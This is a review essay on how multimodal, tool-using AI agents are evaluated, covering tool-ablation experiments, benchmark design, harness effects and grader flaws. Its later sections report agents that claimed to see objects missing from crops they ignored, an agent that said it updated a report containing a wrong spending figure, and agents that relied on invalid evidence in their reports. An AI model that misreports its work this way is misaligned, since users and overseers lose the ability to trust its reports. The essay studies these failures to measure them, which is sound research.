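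Another of their experiments suggests that screen skills still matter a great deal. They kept Opus 4.8 as the main agent and replaced only the screen specialist with SFR-CUA, a smaller model that scored 7.6% on OSWorld 2.0 alone. StateAct's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 dropped from 61.6% to 43.2%, below the score for ordinary screen control. On OSWorld-Verified, the same replacement lowered the score by less than a point. If the whole drop on OSWorld 2.0 came from the 28 tasks that originally used the specialist, those tasks would have lost an average of 71 points each. Some of the drop probably has another cause, such as the agent calling the weaker specialist in more tasks or ordinary variation between runs.

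Yang and colleagues make an exception for visual products such as edited images, page layouts and charts, where the rendered result is what the user wants. StateAct's partial score on editing images, audio, video and 3D models was 54.2%, below its overall average. The exception should also cover visual sources. The café owner's photograph holds the prices only as pixels, so an agent that opens the file with code still has to read them itself or use a tool that can. StateAct's results therefore support the narrower conclusion that direct access avoids misreading information the software already stores as text or numbers.

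### Finding buttons and giving commands

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on screen control with an agent called SeeAct. GPT-4V looked at a web page and described its next action, such as clicking a button labeled "Find Your Truck". The description then had to be matched to an element of the page. The agent completed 37.8% of 90 tasks on live websites with the best automatic matching method, and 51.1% when people did the matching as a stand-in for perfect accuracy at that step.

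The benefit grew with the length of the task, because a click in the wrong place can spoil later steps. Even with perfect matching, the agent failed almost half of the tasks, so locating elements was not its only problem. This oracle substitution shows that one part of perception limited a 2024 agent. Because every task required action, it doesn't show that acting made the agent's perception worse.

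Locating buttons has since become much easier for models. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, had the same Gemini Flash model do four kinds of visual task, including moving through a 3D building and marking objects in a video. The model either clicked on-screen controls or called the same operations as text commands. The scores differed by at most four points, and clicking scored higher on two of the four tasks. The model had to interpret the scene in both versions, so the comparison provides little information about how hard that was, but it suggests that clicking itself now adds little difficulty.

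Agents can also do worse with commands than with a screen. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of 440 desktop tasks, with the same goals, starting files and graders. In one version, agents could use only the mouse and keyboard. In the other, they had to use a prepared set of commands for each program and could not write scripts that edited the files directly. Three models took both versions.

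| Model | Screen only | Commands only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

The best result with commands was 48.2%, for GPT-5.5. Many failures occurred because the commands didn't cover what the task required. After Zhou and colleagues added missing operations, guided by the graders' requirements, success rose to 69.3%. They treat this as an upper bound because ordinary developers wouldn't know what a grader checks. On 343 tasks from *OpenComputer* (2026), the benchmark Zhou and colleagues adapted to make their own, screen agents also succeeded more often than a command-line agent but took at least twice as long.

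These comparisons change both the format of the information and the actions available to the agent. An agent may score low with commands because the commands are incomplete, or high because they carry out steps it would otherwise have to do itself. Neither score can therefore measure how much relying on vision lowers an agent's performance.

### The same tool request, typed or spoken

A cleaner comparison changes only the format of the request. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic voices to turn 313 customer-service requests, each requiring a tool call, into audio. The tools, correct calls and scoring stayed the same. They also tested a third version, in which separate software transcribed the audio before the model received it.

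| Model | Typed | Spoken | Transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Speech lowered the scores by only 1.8 to 4.8 points. Transcription helped one model slightly and hurt the other two, whereas in Shi's experiment a model's own transcript recovered most of the loss. The transcription software made its own mistakes.

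Laskar and colleagues examined cases in which a model succeeded with text but failed with speech. For Gemini, 57% of these failures involved a wrong argument value, such as a misheard name, and 12% involved the wrong tool. Another 26% were wrong decisions about whether to call a tool, so speech may cause errors other than mishearing.

Some of these failures probably had nothing to do with speech. Gemini had 229 of them in 1,878 pairs, or 12%, but its average score fell by only 2.6 points. Other requests must have gone better when spoken, unless partial credit explains the difference. A model whose answers vary between runs would produce changes in both directions even if it received the same text twice. Running the typed version twice would show how many of these changes to expect.

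This experiment measures how much speech lowers scores in a tool-calling task. To find a combination effect, the researchers would also need to measure that drop when the model only has to repeat the details of the request.

Other paired tests leave out tools. *TwinICL* (2026) had models learn tasks from examples given as text or images, and every model tested had higher average accuracy with text. On some tasks the difference was small only because the models were close to guessing in both versions. On *MMCL-Bench*, GPT-5.4 passed 37.5% of a set of visual tasks from the original images and 62.5% when it also received a written description of the relevant details in the test image. These results show that images are harder for the models, but not whether tool use makes them harder still.

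### A two-by-two test in Minecraft

*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) varied both the agent's input and its controls. The agent had to reach goals in Minecraft such as making stone tools, mining diamonds and finding a stronghold, and in this experiment the game paused while it was thinking. It received either screenshots or a text description of its surroundings, and it acted either through the keyboard and mouse or through tools for jobs such as moving, mining and crafting. The score is the average share of checkpoints reached on eight tasks. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.5, with one cell calculated from the published change.

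| | Keyboard and mouse | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 38.6 | 81.0 |
| Screenshots | 38.4 | 32.6 |

Opus scored 0.2 points lower with screenshots than with text when it used the keyboard and mouse, and 48.4 points lower when it used tools. The 48.2-point difference is a combination effect in the sense used earlier for the menu. Comparing ratios instead of differences leads to the same conclusion, because Opus's screenshot score was 99% of its text score with the keyboard and mouse but only 40% with tools.

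GPT-6 Astra followed a similar pattern. Tools raised its score by 48.0 points with text and by less than 9 with screenshots. For GLM-5.3-flash, tools added only 0.1 points with text, so the effect doesn't occur in every model.

Xie and colleagues conclude that tools help much more once perception is no longer the bottleneck. This is plausible, since a tool for mining a block is of little use to an agent that can't tell where the block is. But the tools required different inputs in the two rows of the table. With screenshots, the agent had to specify a target by its pixel coordinates, an extra visual task that the text version removed.

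The two inputs also held different information. The text could give the agent's exact position and inventory, while a screenshot shows scenery that the text leaves out. When Opus used the keyboard and mouse and received both a screenshot and a short text readout, it scored 55.8, well above its score with either screenshots or text alone. The text-and-tools setup also kept a map and notes for the agent, which may have added to its advantage. Each result comes from one run of eight tasks, although chance alone is unlikely to explain a 48-point difference.

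The result is therefore good evidence that weak visual information can cancel most of the benefit of good tools, but weaker evidence that using tools makes a model's perception less accurate. An experiment could test the second claim by asking the agent to name and locate the objects in the same screenshots, once as a separate question and once just before each tool call.

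## Experiments that remove tools or blank out what they return

An agent that enlarges part of a photograph and then answers correctly may have found the answer in the enlargement, or may have already seen it in the original. The record of tool calls can look the same in both cases. Researchers tell them apart by removing the tool, or by letting the agent call it but giving back a useless result.

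*With Tools or Because of Tools?* describes an example in which an agent must name the material of a glove in a picture of street food. The agent writes and runs a short program and answers correctly, but the program only displays the original picture again. A model without tools also answers correctly.

### Two agents with and without their tools

The paper studies Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two small open models that write and run code while reasoning about an image, for example to crop it or do calculations with numbers from it. It compares five settings on 15 benchmarks, most of which are older tests covering photographs, text recognition, charts and mathematics.

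In the first setting, the agent works normally. In the second, the same agent is told not to write code. The third uses a separate model that still receives the images and was trained on the same pool of questions, but without any tool calls. The last two settings edit the record of a normal run before the agent gives its final answer. One keeps the tool call and replaces its result with an empty placeholder, while the other keeps the result and deletes the call.

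Forbidding tools changed most scores by only a few points. On V* Bench, which asks about small objects in large photographs, Thyme scored 82.7% with tools and 83.8% without them, while DeepEyesV2 scored 82.2% with tools and 80.6% without. Tools raised DeepEyesV2's score by 8 points on TreeBench, a harder test of visual detail, but lowered it by 5 points on the mathematics test WeMath.

As mentioned earlier, tool-free settings also solved 93.2% of DeepEyesV2's successes and 96.0% of Thyme's. Those figures combine results from the same agent with tools forbidden and from the separately trained model. With the same agent alone, the paper's per-benchmark results work out to about 85% for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme.

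Thyme's percentage is also weak evidence about its tool calls, because it called a tool on only about 800 of some 28,000 problems, while DeepEyesV2 did so on nearly all of them. Most of Thyme's successes "with tools" were therefore answers it gave without calling a tool, although tools were available.

The paper separately examines the problems on which each agent called a tool. For each problem, it compares the agent's result with its result when tools were forbidden, which gives four possible outcomes.

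| Outcome | Without tools | With tools | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success kept | Right | Right | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Failure left | Wrong | Wrong | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Error repaired | Wrong | Right | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Error caused | Right | Wrong | 9.4% | 4.0% |

The net effect on accuracy is the errors repaired minus the errors caused, which averages −0.1 points for DeepEyesV2 and +0.5 for Thyme. The effect varies by benchmark. On TreeBench, DeepEyesV2 repaired 19.3% of answers and made 10.9% wrong. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems, with or without a tool, a comparison of two single runs will show about 25 repairs and 25 new errors. The paper reports that total scores moved by at most 1.3 points between repeated runs, but not how many individual answers changed.

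Removing only the tool's result had little effect on DeepEyesV2. On ChartQA, a test of questions about charts, it scored 88.1% normally, 87.1% without the result and 80.2% without the call. The paper concludes that DeepEyesV2 depends more on the form of the call than on what the tool returns. Alternatively, the code in the call may contain numbers the model has already read from the chart, so deleting the call would remove information too. Thyme's scores barely changed in either setting, as expected of an agent that rarely calls a tool.

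A model judge also read the tool-using runs and labeled some calls as genuine contributions, meaning that the result was new and correct and the agent used it properly. With tools forbidden, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of the problems with such calls, and Thyme solved 79.4%. The judge's label is therefore a poor substitute for removing the tool. *AgriGym* (2026), a benchmark of farming advice, uses a model judge to decide whether evidence from tools helped answer the question, so it may give credit for evidence the agent didn't need.

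### Questions that require a closer look

A model can often answer the questions in V* Bench from the whole picture, so a tool can add little. For *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions meant to prevent this. They chose crowded images, such as street scenes, packed shelves and maps, and searched them at full resolution for a small detail, such as a distant shop sign or the title of a book. They then wrote a question about that detail that didn't give away the answer. Other team members checked that the answer was unique, clear in a close-up and not visible at a glance. In 99% of the questions, the detail takes up no more than 1% of the image.

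The model first sees a low-resolution version of the whole picture and can then call a crop tool, which returns part of the picture at higher resolution. In one test, the tool instead returned a black patch the same size as the crop. The model could still choose where to crop and how often.

| Model | Question only | Image, no tools | Black patches | Real crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 16.3% | 12.0% | 56.0% |
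| GPT-5.4 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 11.4% |

Gemini scored 44 points higher with real crops than with black patches, so on these questions it used what the tool returned. Further tests support this. Gemini scored 25.7% when the tool returned a random part of the image, but only 13.3% when that part never included the relevant detail. It scored 14.0% with blurred crops, which keep the general scene but lose the detail.

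The automatic grader was slightly lenient, but not enough to affect this conclusion. When people checked the grading of one Gemini run that used real crops, the score fell from 55.3% to 52.3%.

At least one of GPT-5.4's crops contained the whole detail in 77.0% of runs, almost the same as Gemini's 77.8%, so looking in the wrong places doesn't explain its lower score. In those runs, GPT-5.4 made nearly ten more crops on average after the first such crop, and often still answered wrongly. Some of the crops that contained the detail may have been too large to show it clearly. In one of Gemini's runs, the first crop containing the detail covered about a quarter of the picture.

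Chen and colleagues looked for details that need a close-up, so their results show that a crop can determine the answer, but not how often ordinary tasks depend on one. The benefit also depends on the first view. A model that received the whole picture at full resolution might need fewer crops.

### Training an agent without returned images

An agent that has always received images from its tools may do badly with blank output simply because blank output is new to it. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, avoid this problem by withholding the images during training as well. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on the same 65,000 examples of tool use. One copy received the image crops it requested, and the other received a fixed line of text in place of each crop. Both always received the original image.

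Across six image tests, the copy without returned images averaged 71.2% and the copy with them averaged 69.8%. On V* Bench, the copy without them scored 78.0% and the copy with them scored 78.5%. The copy without them took 2.9 seconds per question, compared with 4.1 seconds for the other.

Shao and colleagues propose that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes before the image comes back, which states where to look and what to look for. Their results better support the narrower finding that the returned images added little. The original model, which was not trained to use tools, averages 73.9% on the same six tests when it simply answers the question. Both trained copies score lower, so neither shows a benefit over answering directly.

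In a smaller experiment, Shao and colleagues removed the reasoning, the code or both from the training examples and averaged the model's scores on three tests. It scored 73.1% with both, 66.3% with reasoning alone, 61.8% with code alone and 71.6% with neither. They attribute the 71.6% to the original model's ability to answer directly. That is plausible, but the same ability could also account for most of the 73.1%.

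They then trained both copies further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. The copy that received real crops stopped calling tools by step 300, and at step 800 it made no calls on any of the six tests. It scored 75.4% on V* Bench, about 3 points lower than before this training, while its score on HR-Bench 4K, a test with high-resolution photographs, rose from 69.3% to 76.6%. From these scores alone, a reader could easily believe that the agent was still using its tools.

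The copy without returned images kept calling tools on about 75% of questions, but its average score was 69.3%, slightly lower than before the extra training. Shao and colleagues suggest that the first copy learned to answer directly because doing so earned a similar reward in fewer steps. They ran this comparison once, with one small model, and acknowledge that other developers have kept tool use stable by starting with more training data.

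Training can also produce an agent that keeps calling a tool but ignores the result. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the training of DeepEyes, the predecessor of DeepEyesV2. During training, the model's accuracy on V* Bench without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They also tested it by replacing its first crop with a random part of the image that didn't contain the object in question. The model wrote that it could see the object in 51.7% of these cases at the start of training and 100% at the end.

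They explain that once a model can answer from the whole picture, it earns the same reward whether or not it reads the crop. To correct this, they chose training questions where the right crop still improved the model's answers, and also rewarded the model for answering directly when it could. The resulting model correctly stated whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes. Its accuracy on V* Bench was 90.1%, up from 78.5% for the model they started with.

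### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Tools can raise a model's score only by correcting answers it would otherwise get wrong. DeepEyesV2 scored 80.6% on V* Bench without tools, so tools could add at most 19.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.3% on VisualNeedle without tools and gained 39.7 of a possible 83.7 points with them.

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they ran the same nine models on V* Bench and VisualNeedle. When black patches replaced the crops, the models scored between 76% and 87% on V* Bench and between 7% and 15% on VisualNeedle. Because the models and the blanking were the same, most of the difference must come from what the questions require.

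How much tools help also depends on the model. DeepEyes scored 9.0% on VisualNeedle without tools and 7.7% with them, although it had more room to improve than Gemini did. On V* Bench, where tools did little for Thyme and DeepEyesV2, GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% with real crops and 75.9% with black patches. Results from small agents on older tests therefore don't reliably show whether a current agent benefits from its tools.

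However, part of GPT-5.4's 21-point difference may come from the black patches lowering its score. On HR-Bench, Kimi K2.5 scored 42.5% when it received only the question and 36.5% when it received the whole picture and a tool that returned black patches. Useless tool output can evidently hurt a model's score more than withholding the picture does. Chen and colleagues don't report V* Bench scores without tools for these models, so we can't tell how much of the difference is benefit from real tool output and how much is harm from the black patches.

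The type of tool also affects the result. A crop shows part of a picture the model already has, while an image generator can draw something new. In *Reasoning with Image Generation*, Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave models a generator that could, for example, turn dashed lines into solid ones or combine two views of a room into a floor plan. When they removed the generator's contribution and kept everything else the same, performance fell on all six tasks. Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to current benchmarks and name mental rotation and folding as tasks where returned images might matter.

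### Controls for tests that combine vision and tools

Removing every tool would be uninformative in the café owner's spreadsheet task, because the agent could not make a file. A tester should leave the spreadsheet tools in place and change only what helps the agent see. The table shows how this could work.

| Change to the café task | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Remove the photograph | The request gives away the prices, or the agent can guess them |
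| Keep the photograph but remove the zoom and rendering tools | The first look was enough |
| Let the zoom tool return black patches | The agent doesn't need the enlarged image |
| Let the zoom tool return a different part of the menu | The agent doesn't need the part it asked for |

A tester who uses black patches still needs to run the version without zoom to see whether the patches themselves lower the score. *AgentVista* removed tasks that one model could solve without tools, but another model might still solve some of the remaining tasks without them.

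Testers could use a similar method to check whether an agent inspects its own work. When the agent asks to see its finished spreadsheet, the rendering tool could return a picture of someone else's. An agent that examines the picture should notice that the contents don't match its own. If it approves the sheet anyway, it isn't checking what the tool returns. This test is informative even when the agent scores well, and it would expose an agent that renders every file because its instructions require it but doesn't examine the result.

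Experiments should also remove one source of information at a time. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had agents take part in psychology experiments through a web browser. In four of the experiments, the researchers removed the screenshots but kept the page's text and list of buttons, and scores fell by 31% to 53%. The agents clearly relied on the screenshots, but a screenshot shows both the material for the experiment and the current state of the page, so we can't tell from the drop which of these the agents were missing.

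Averages alone would hide much of what such controls reveal, so a benchmark should also publish the four outcomes for each task and how often the agent called each tool. *R²* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2026) compares several attempts at each question with and without tools, which reduces the effect of chance. Tools raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average across seven image benchmarks from 57.2% to 63.3%, but they clearly helped on at most 12.44% of the questions in any one benchmark. On V* Bench and HR-Bench, the model reliably solved more than 60% of the questions with or without tools.

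## Whether low joint scores reflect combined skills or harder tests

Unlike the experiments in the last two sections, most published comparisons change several things at once. They put a model's score on a joint benchmark next to its scores on separate ones, but the joint tasks are usually also longer and graded more strictly.

### Three models on separate and joint tests

The table gives three scores for each of three models. In MMMU-Pro, the models answered questions about images without using tools. MCP-Atlas tests tool use on text, and MM-ToolSandBox tests image understanding and tool use together.

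| Model | MMMU-Pro | MCP-Atlas | MM-ToolSandBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.6% | 62.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 67.2% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 69.2% | 48.1% |

The separate scores for Opus 4.5 come from the system card Anthropic published for that model's successor in February 2026. The separate scores for the other two models come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026). The joint scores come from the August 2026 version of the MM-ToolSandBox paper by Ma and colleagues.

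Subtracting the joint score from the MCP-Atlas score gives 13.5 points for Opus 4.5, 25.7 for GPT-5.4 and 21.1 for Gemini. These differences don't measure the effect of combining skills, because the MCP-Atlas tasks are not text versions of the MM-ToolSandBox tasks. The size of the gap also depends on which text benchmark is used. Gemini scored 99.3% on the telecom part of τ²-bench and 48.8% on Toolathlon, which would make its gap 51 points or less than 1.

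Multiplying the two separate scores doesn't predict the joint score either. The product is 44% for Opus 4.5, which scored higher than that on the joint test, and 55% for GPT-5.4, which scored much lower. GPT-5.4's joint score is even below the lower Fréchet bound of 48.4%, but that bound doesn't apply to scores from different tasks.

The table is more useful for comparing rankings. Opus 4.5 scored lowest on both separate tests and highest on the joint one, so a buyer who relied on the separate scores could have picked the wrong model for this kind of work. The reversal is not certain, however, because Opus 4.5 passed only 19 more of the 258 scenarios than GPT-5.4, and its role in checking the scenarios may have favored it. OpenAI also ran MMMU-Pro at a higher reasoning effort than Ma and colleagues used for the joint test.

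### Long tasks without images

If length and strict grading are enough to produce low scores, long text tasks should have low scores too, and they do. Li and colleagues list scores of 54.6% for GPT-5.4 and 48.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the long office tasks in Toolathlon. Gemini scores almost the same on MM-ToolSandBox.

A score of 20% or 30% on a joint test is not in itself a sign of trouble with images, because models can score about as low on command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 21.1% of the 74 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where it had to read a screen. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.4% and 27.3%. These scores don't prove that reading the screen is easy, because benchmark designers choose how hard to make their tasks. Terminal-Bench's designers made version 3.0 harder because models had already solved many of the older tasks.

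MM-ToolSandBox also provides some evidence that task length affects scores. Agents did best in scenarios where the user changes the goal halfway through. Ma and colleagues explain that the grader checks only what the agent does after the change, so the graded part of the task is shorter. Agents also did worse at updating or deleting existing records than at creating new ones, although that difficulty has little to do with vision.

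### One harness for text and multimodal tasks

A better comparison keeps the harness and scoring rules the same. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 161 text tasks and 101 multimodal ones. The text tasks involve working with software services, and the multimodal ones use videos, documents, images, and code for visual products such as web pages. Each model attempted each task three times, and an attempt passed if it scored above 0.75, including partial credit. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed on all three attempts.

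| Model | Text | All multimodal | Documents and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.2% | 25.7% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 15.8% | 40.9% |

The kind of material explains a large part of these drops, while a change of harness or a stricter pass mark can't explain them. About half of the multimodal tasks use video, and no model passed more than 15.4% of the video tasks three times in a row. On documents and images, GPT-5.4 came within 6 points of its text score. The difference was 15 points for Gemini and 25 for Opus 4.6, but there are only 22 such tasks, so a single task changes a score by 4.5 points.

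Opus 4.6 passed 65.1% of the hardest text tasks, which require it to coordinate several services. Long chains of tool calls are therefore unlikely to explain its whole drop to 45.5%. But the document tasks also require skills such as reasoning across pages, and Ye and colleagues didn't run typed versions of them. The rest of the drop could come from weak vision alone, without any extra difficulty in combining vision with tools.

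Ye and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that text performance doesn't predict multimodal ability. They base it on GPT-5.4's move from third place on text tasks to first on multimodal ones, but GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by only one multimodal task, and the text and multimodal rankings of all nine models have a correlation of about 0.83. GPT-5.4 also finished well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in their evaluation but behind it on MM-ToolSandBox. The ranking on one joint benchmark may therefore depend as much on its particular tasks as on a general ability to combine skills.

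### Faulty tasks and graders

Some scores are wrong because the test is flawed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) applied a checklist to ten agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they set up tasks, and these flaws were especially common in benchmarks that give agents tools. Seven had flaws in how they judged results.

These faults can raise or lower scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) collects examples from published audits. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, probably because the database should stay unchanged when the agent is supposed to refuse a request. In OSWorld's Chrome tasks, broken graders caused testers to underestimate performance by 28%. The τ-bench fault inflates a text-only score and the OSWorld fault lowers a joint score, so together they would make the difference between text and joint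 tasks look larger than it is.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues checked 150 runs that the original graders of five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed the 74 on which the models disagreed, plus 30 others. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had succeeded but the grader had rejected its result. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task requires the agent to report the battery percentage of a virtual computer that has no battery.

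If 15.3% of a benchmark's failures were wrong in this way, correcting them would raise a score of 40% to at most about 49%, so the agent would still fail about half of the tasks. The true share of wrong failures could be anywhere from 10% to 22%, and it varies between benchmarks. Dong and colleagues found none among 24 failed runs on WorkArena, a test of office administration software, but 10 among 57 on OSWorld. They sampled only failures, so they can't say how many recorded successes were wrong.

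Strict grading makes small grader errors more important. Suppose a grader rejects 1% of correctly met requirements, and its errors are independent. An agent that does everything right will then pass a task with one requirement 99% of the time, but a task with 27 requirements only 76% of the time.

The choice of grader also matters when a model does the judging. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared five graders, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 2,586 requirements from 100 personal-assistant tasks. People had already recorded the correct verdict for each requirement. A grader that read only the agent's reply had an F1 score of 0.65 for detecting unmet requirements, while the paper's own system, SAURON, scored 0.96. SAURON searches both the final state and the trajectory, and a separate step checks each claim against its source.

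Access to more evidence isn't enough by itself. One of the other graders could also inspect the final state and the trajectory but scored only 0.52. Ye and colleagues gave a model judge the full transcript and the code of their own grader, and it still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their rules detected. Adding the service logs didn't help it find any of those 12. A judge that misses violations would raise an agent's score, whereas the errors Dong and colleagues found would lower it.

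### How much the harness changes results

Estimates of the harness's effect range from almost nothing to nearly 50 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a harness built for coding and 34% with a general one, while the difference for the older o4-mini was almost 48 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, tested three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task 32%.

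Some of the largest differences reflect how well someone connected the harness to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Small samples can also exaggerate the effect of a harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness on τ-bench lowered GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 points. But that drop was only four tasks out of 15, and chance variation in a single run was about half as large.

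Averages can hide an effect that depends on which model is paired with which harness. WeaveBench is a joint benchmark of 114 tasks that combine screen-based and command-line work. The table shows two of the models its designers tested.

| Model | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.9% | 35.1% |

On WeaveBench, each of the two models scored far higher in the harness made by its own developer. Switching harnesses changes each model's score by 20 points or more, but in opposite directions, so Claude Code's average lead is only 4 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the difference between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the difference between the best and worst harnesses. Its calculation assumes that a harness has the same effect on every model, so it would miss a pattern like this one.

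A better process can also raise joint scores considerably. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three copies of a model: a manager that sets the next subtask, an executor that carries it out, and an auditor that inspects the result but cannot change it. On WeaveBench, a joint benchmark, this raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's score from 51.8% in ordinary Claude Code to 80.7%. The gain was only 7.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has no screen to read. But on OSWorld 2.0, also a joint benchmark, the same model's score rose only from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three tasks to nine.

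For tasks with images, the setup also determines what the model sees. OpenAI originally reported a score of 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified. The same model scored 74.0% with a new setting that keeps screenshots at their original resolution. The first score was therefore about 9 points too low as a measure of the limit of the model's vision.

The interface for calling tools had a smaller effect on scores in MM-ToolSandBox. Ma and colleagues at Apple compared having agents write code with having them make structured tool calls. Writing code raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success by 7.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.2, while Kimi 2.6 did better with structured calls. Reducing the number of tools from 511 to 30, with the same functions available, made no consistent difference. The interface and the number of tools are therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-5.4 failed most of the scenarios.

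The choice of harness can also change which model ranks highest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models, with 1 meaning complete agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, though the latter estimate is very uncertain, ranging from almost 0 to 0.58. Harnesses for web agents may differ more because they can present a page in different ways.

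### Whether results vary more with images

An agent can also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Ye and colleagues measured how often each model passed a task on all three attempts and divided that by how often it passed at least once. The ratio was 0.37 for video, 0.48 for code and 0.53 for documents and images. For the same nine models on text tasks, it works out to about 0.75. Ye and colleagues suggest that tasks with more perceptual uncertainty produce more variable results.

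The ratio exaggerates the difference because it falls whenever tasks get harder. It is 0.73 if an agent has a 90% chance of passing each task and 0.14 if the chance is 50%, whether or not the tasks include images. Nemotron 3 Super, a weak model tested only on text, had a ratio of 0.20 on the text tool tasks.

Another measure of consistency is the share of tasks on which a model passed some attempts and failed others. This share averaged 19% on the text tasks and 22% on the multimodal ones, a much smaller difference. The strongest models were less consistent on the multimodal tasks, with the share rising from 10% to 28% for Opus 4.6 and from 16% to 30% for GPT-5.4. For Kimi K2.5 it fell from 31% to 22%. Some of these changes also reflect difficulty, since a model that passes nearly every text task has few on which its results can vary.

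Results on long text tasks can be just as inconsistent. On Toolathlon, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 62.0% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 34.3% every time, so its result varied on 28% of them. On CAR-bench, another test of tool use on text, Opus 4.5 passed 65% of tasks on an average attempt and 52% in all three. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran many agent setups repeatedly on four tasks, including predicting gene promoters and estimating the redshift of galaxies. In 42% of cases, a setup finished the task in some runs but not in others.

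Unreliable tools can have the same effect. Ye and colleagues caused up to 60% of tool calls in text tasks to return an error or respond slowly. The share of tasks that models passed at least once barely changed, but the share they passed every time fell by as much as 24 points. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines chance, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's plan as possible causes of inconsistency. All three also occur in tasks without images.

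A steady overall score can hide this variation. When Ma and colleagues repeated whole runs of MM-ToolSandBox, the overall score had a standard deviation below 1.3 points. That would still be possible if agents had a 50% chance of success on about a sixth of the scenarios and always got the same result on each of the rest. A tester would have to run typed and photographed versions of the same tasks repeatedly to find out whether images make agents less consistent, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

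### When a finished task contains a wrong value

If an agent stops and reports that it can't read the café's menu, the owner knows to do the job by hand, but the owner may not notice one wrong price in a tidy spreadsheet from the agent until a customer pays it.

An agent with a higher success rate can therefore be less useful. Suppose that checking a spreadsheet takes the owner 5 minutes and redoing it takes 15. One agent gets 70 of 100 menus right and openly gives up on the other 30, which the owner spends 450 minutes redoing. Another agent finishes all 100, but 10 of them contain a wrong price. The owner doesn't know which 10, so they check all 100 and redo the faulty ones, which takes 650 minutes.

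Sanayei and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind. A user asked an agent to track their February spending and update a report on their savings for a house. The agent said it had updated the report, but the report listed $1,147 in Amazon spending, while the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. The task involved no images, so an agent can make this kind of mistake even when it doesn't need vision.

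Such mistakes were common on MM-ToolSandBox. Opus 4.5 carried out the main action in 227 of the 258 scenarios, and the judge found wrong information in 70 of those 227 (31%). The true share may be somewhat lower because the judge was stricter than the human experts, but users would still have had good reason to check finished results.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents avoid conclusions the evidence doesn't support. At some points in its data-analysis tasks, a diagnostic shows that the next step would be invalid. Experts who read a sample of the finished reports estimated that agents relied on invalid evidence at 47% of these points, give or take about 15 percentage points. In some other reports, the agent had made the invalid calculation but left it out of the report or replaced it with an acceptable one. A grader that looks only at the calculations would treat both cases as equally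 serious, although the reader is misled only when the report relies on the invalid evidence.

### What separate tests do better

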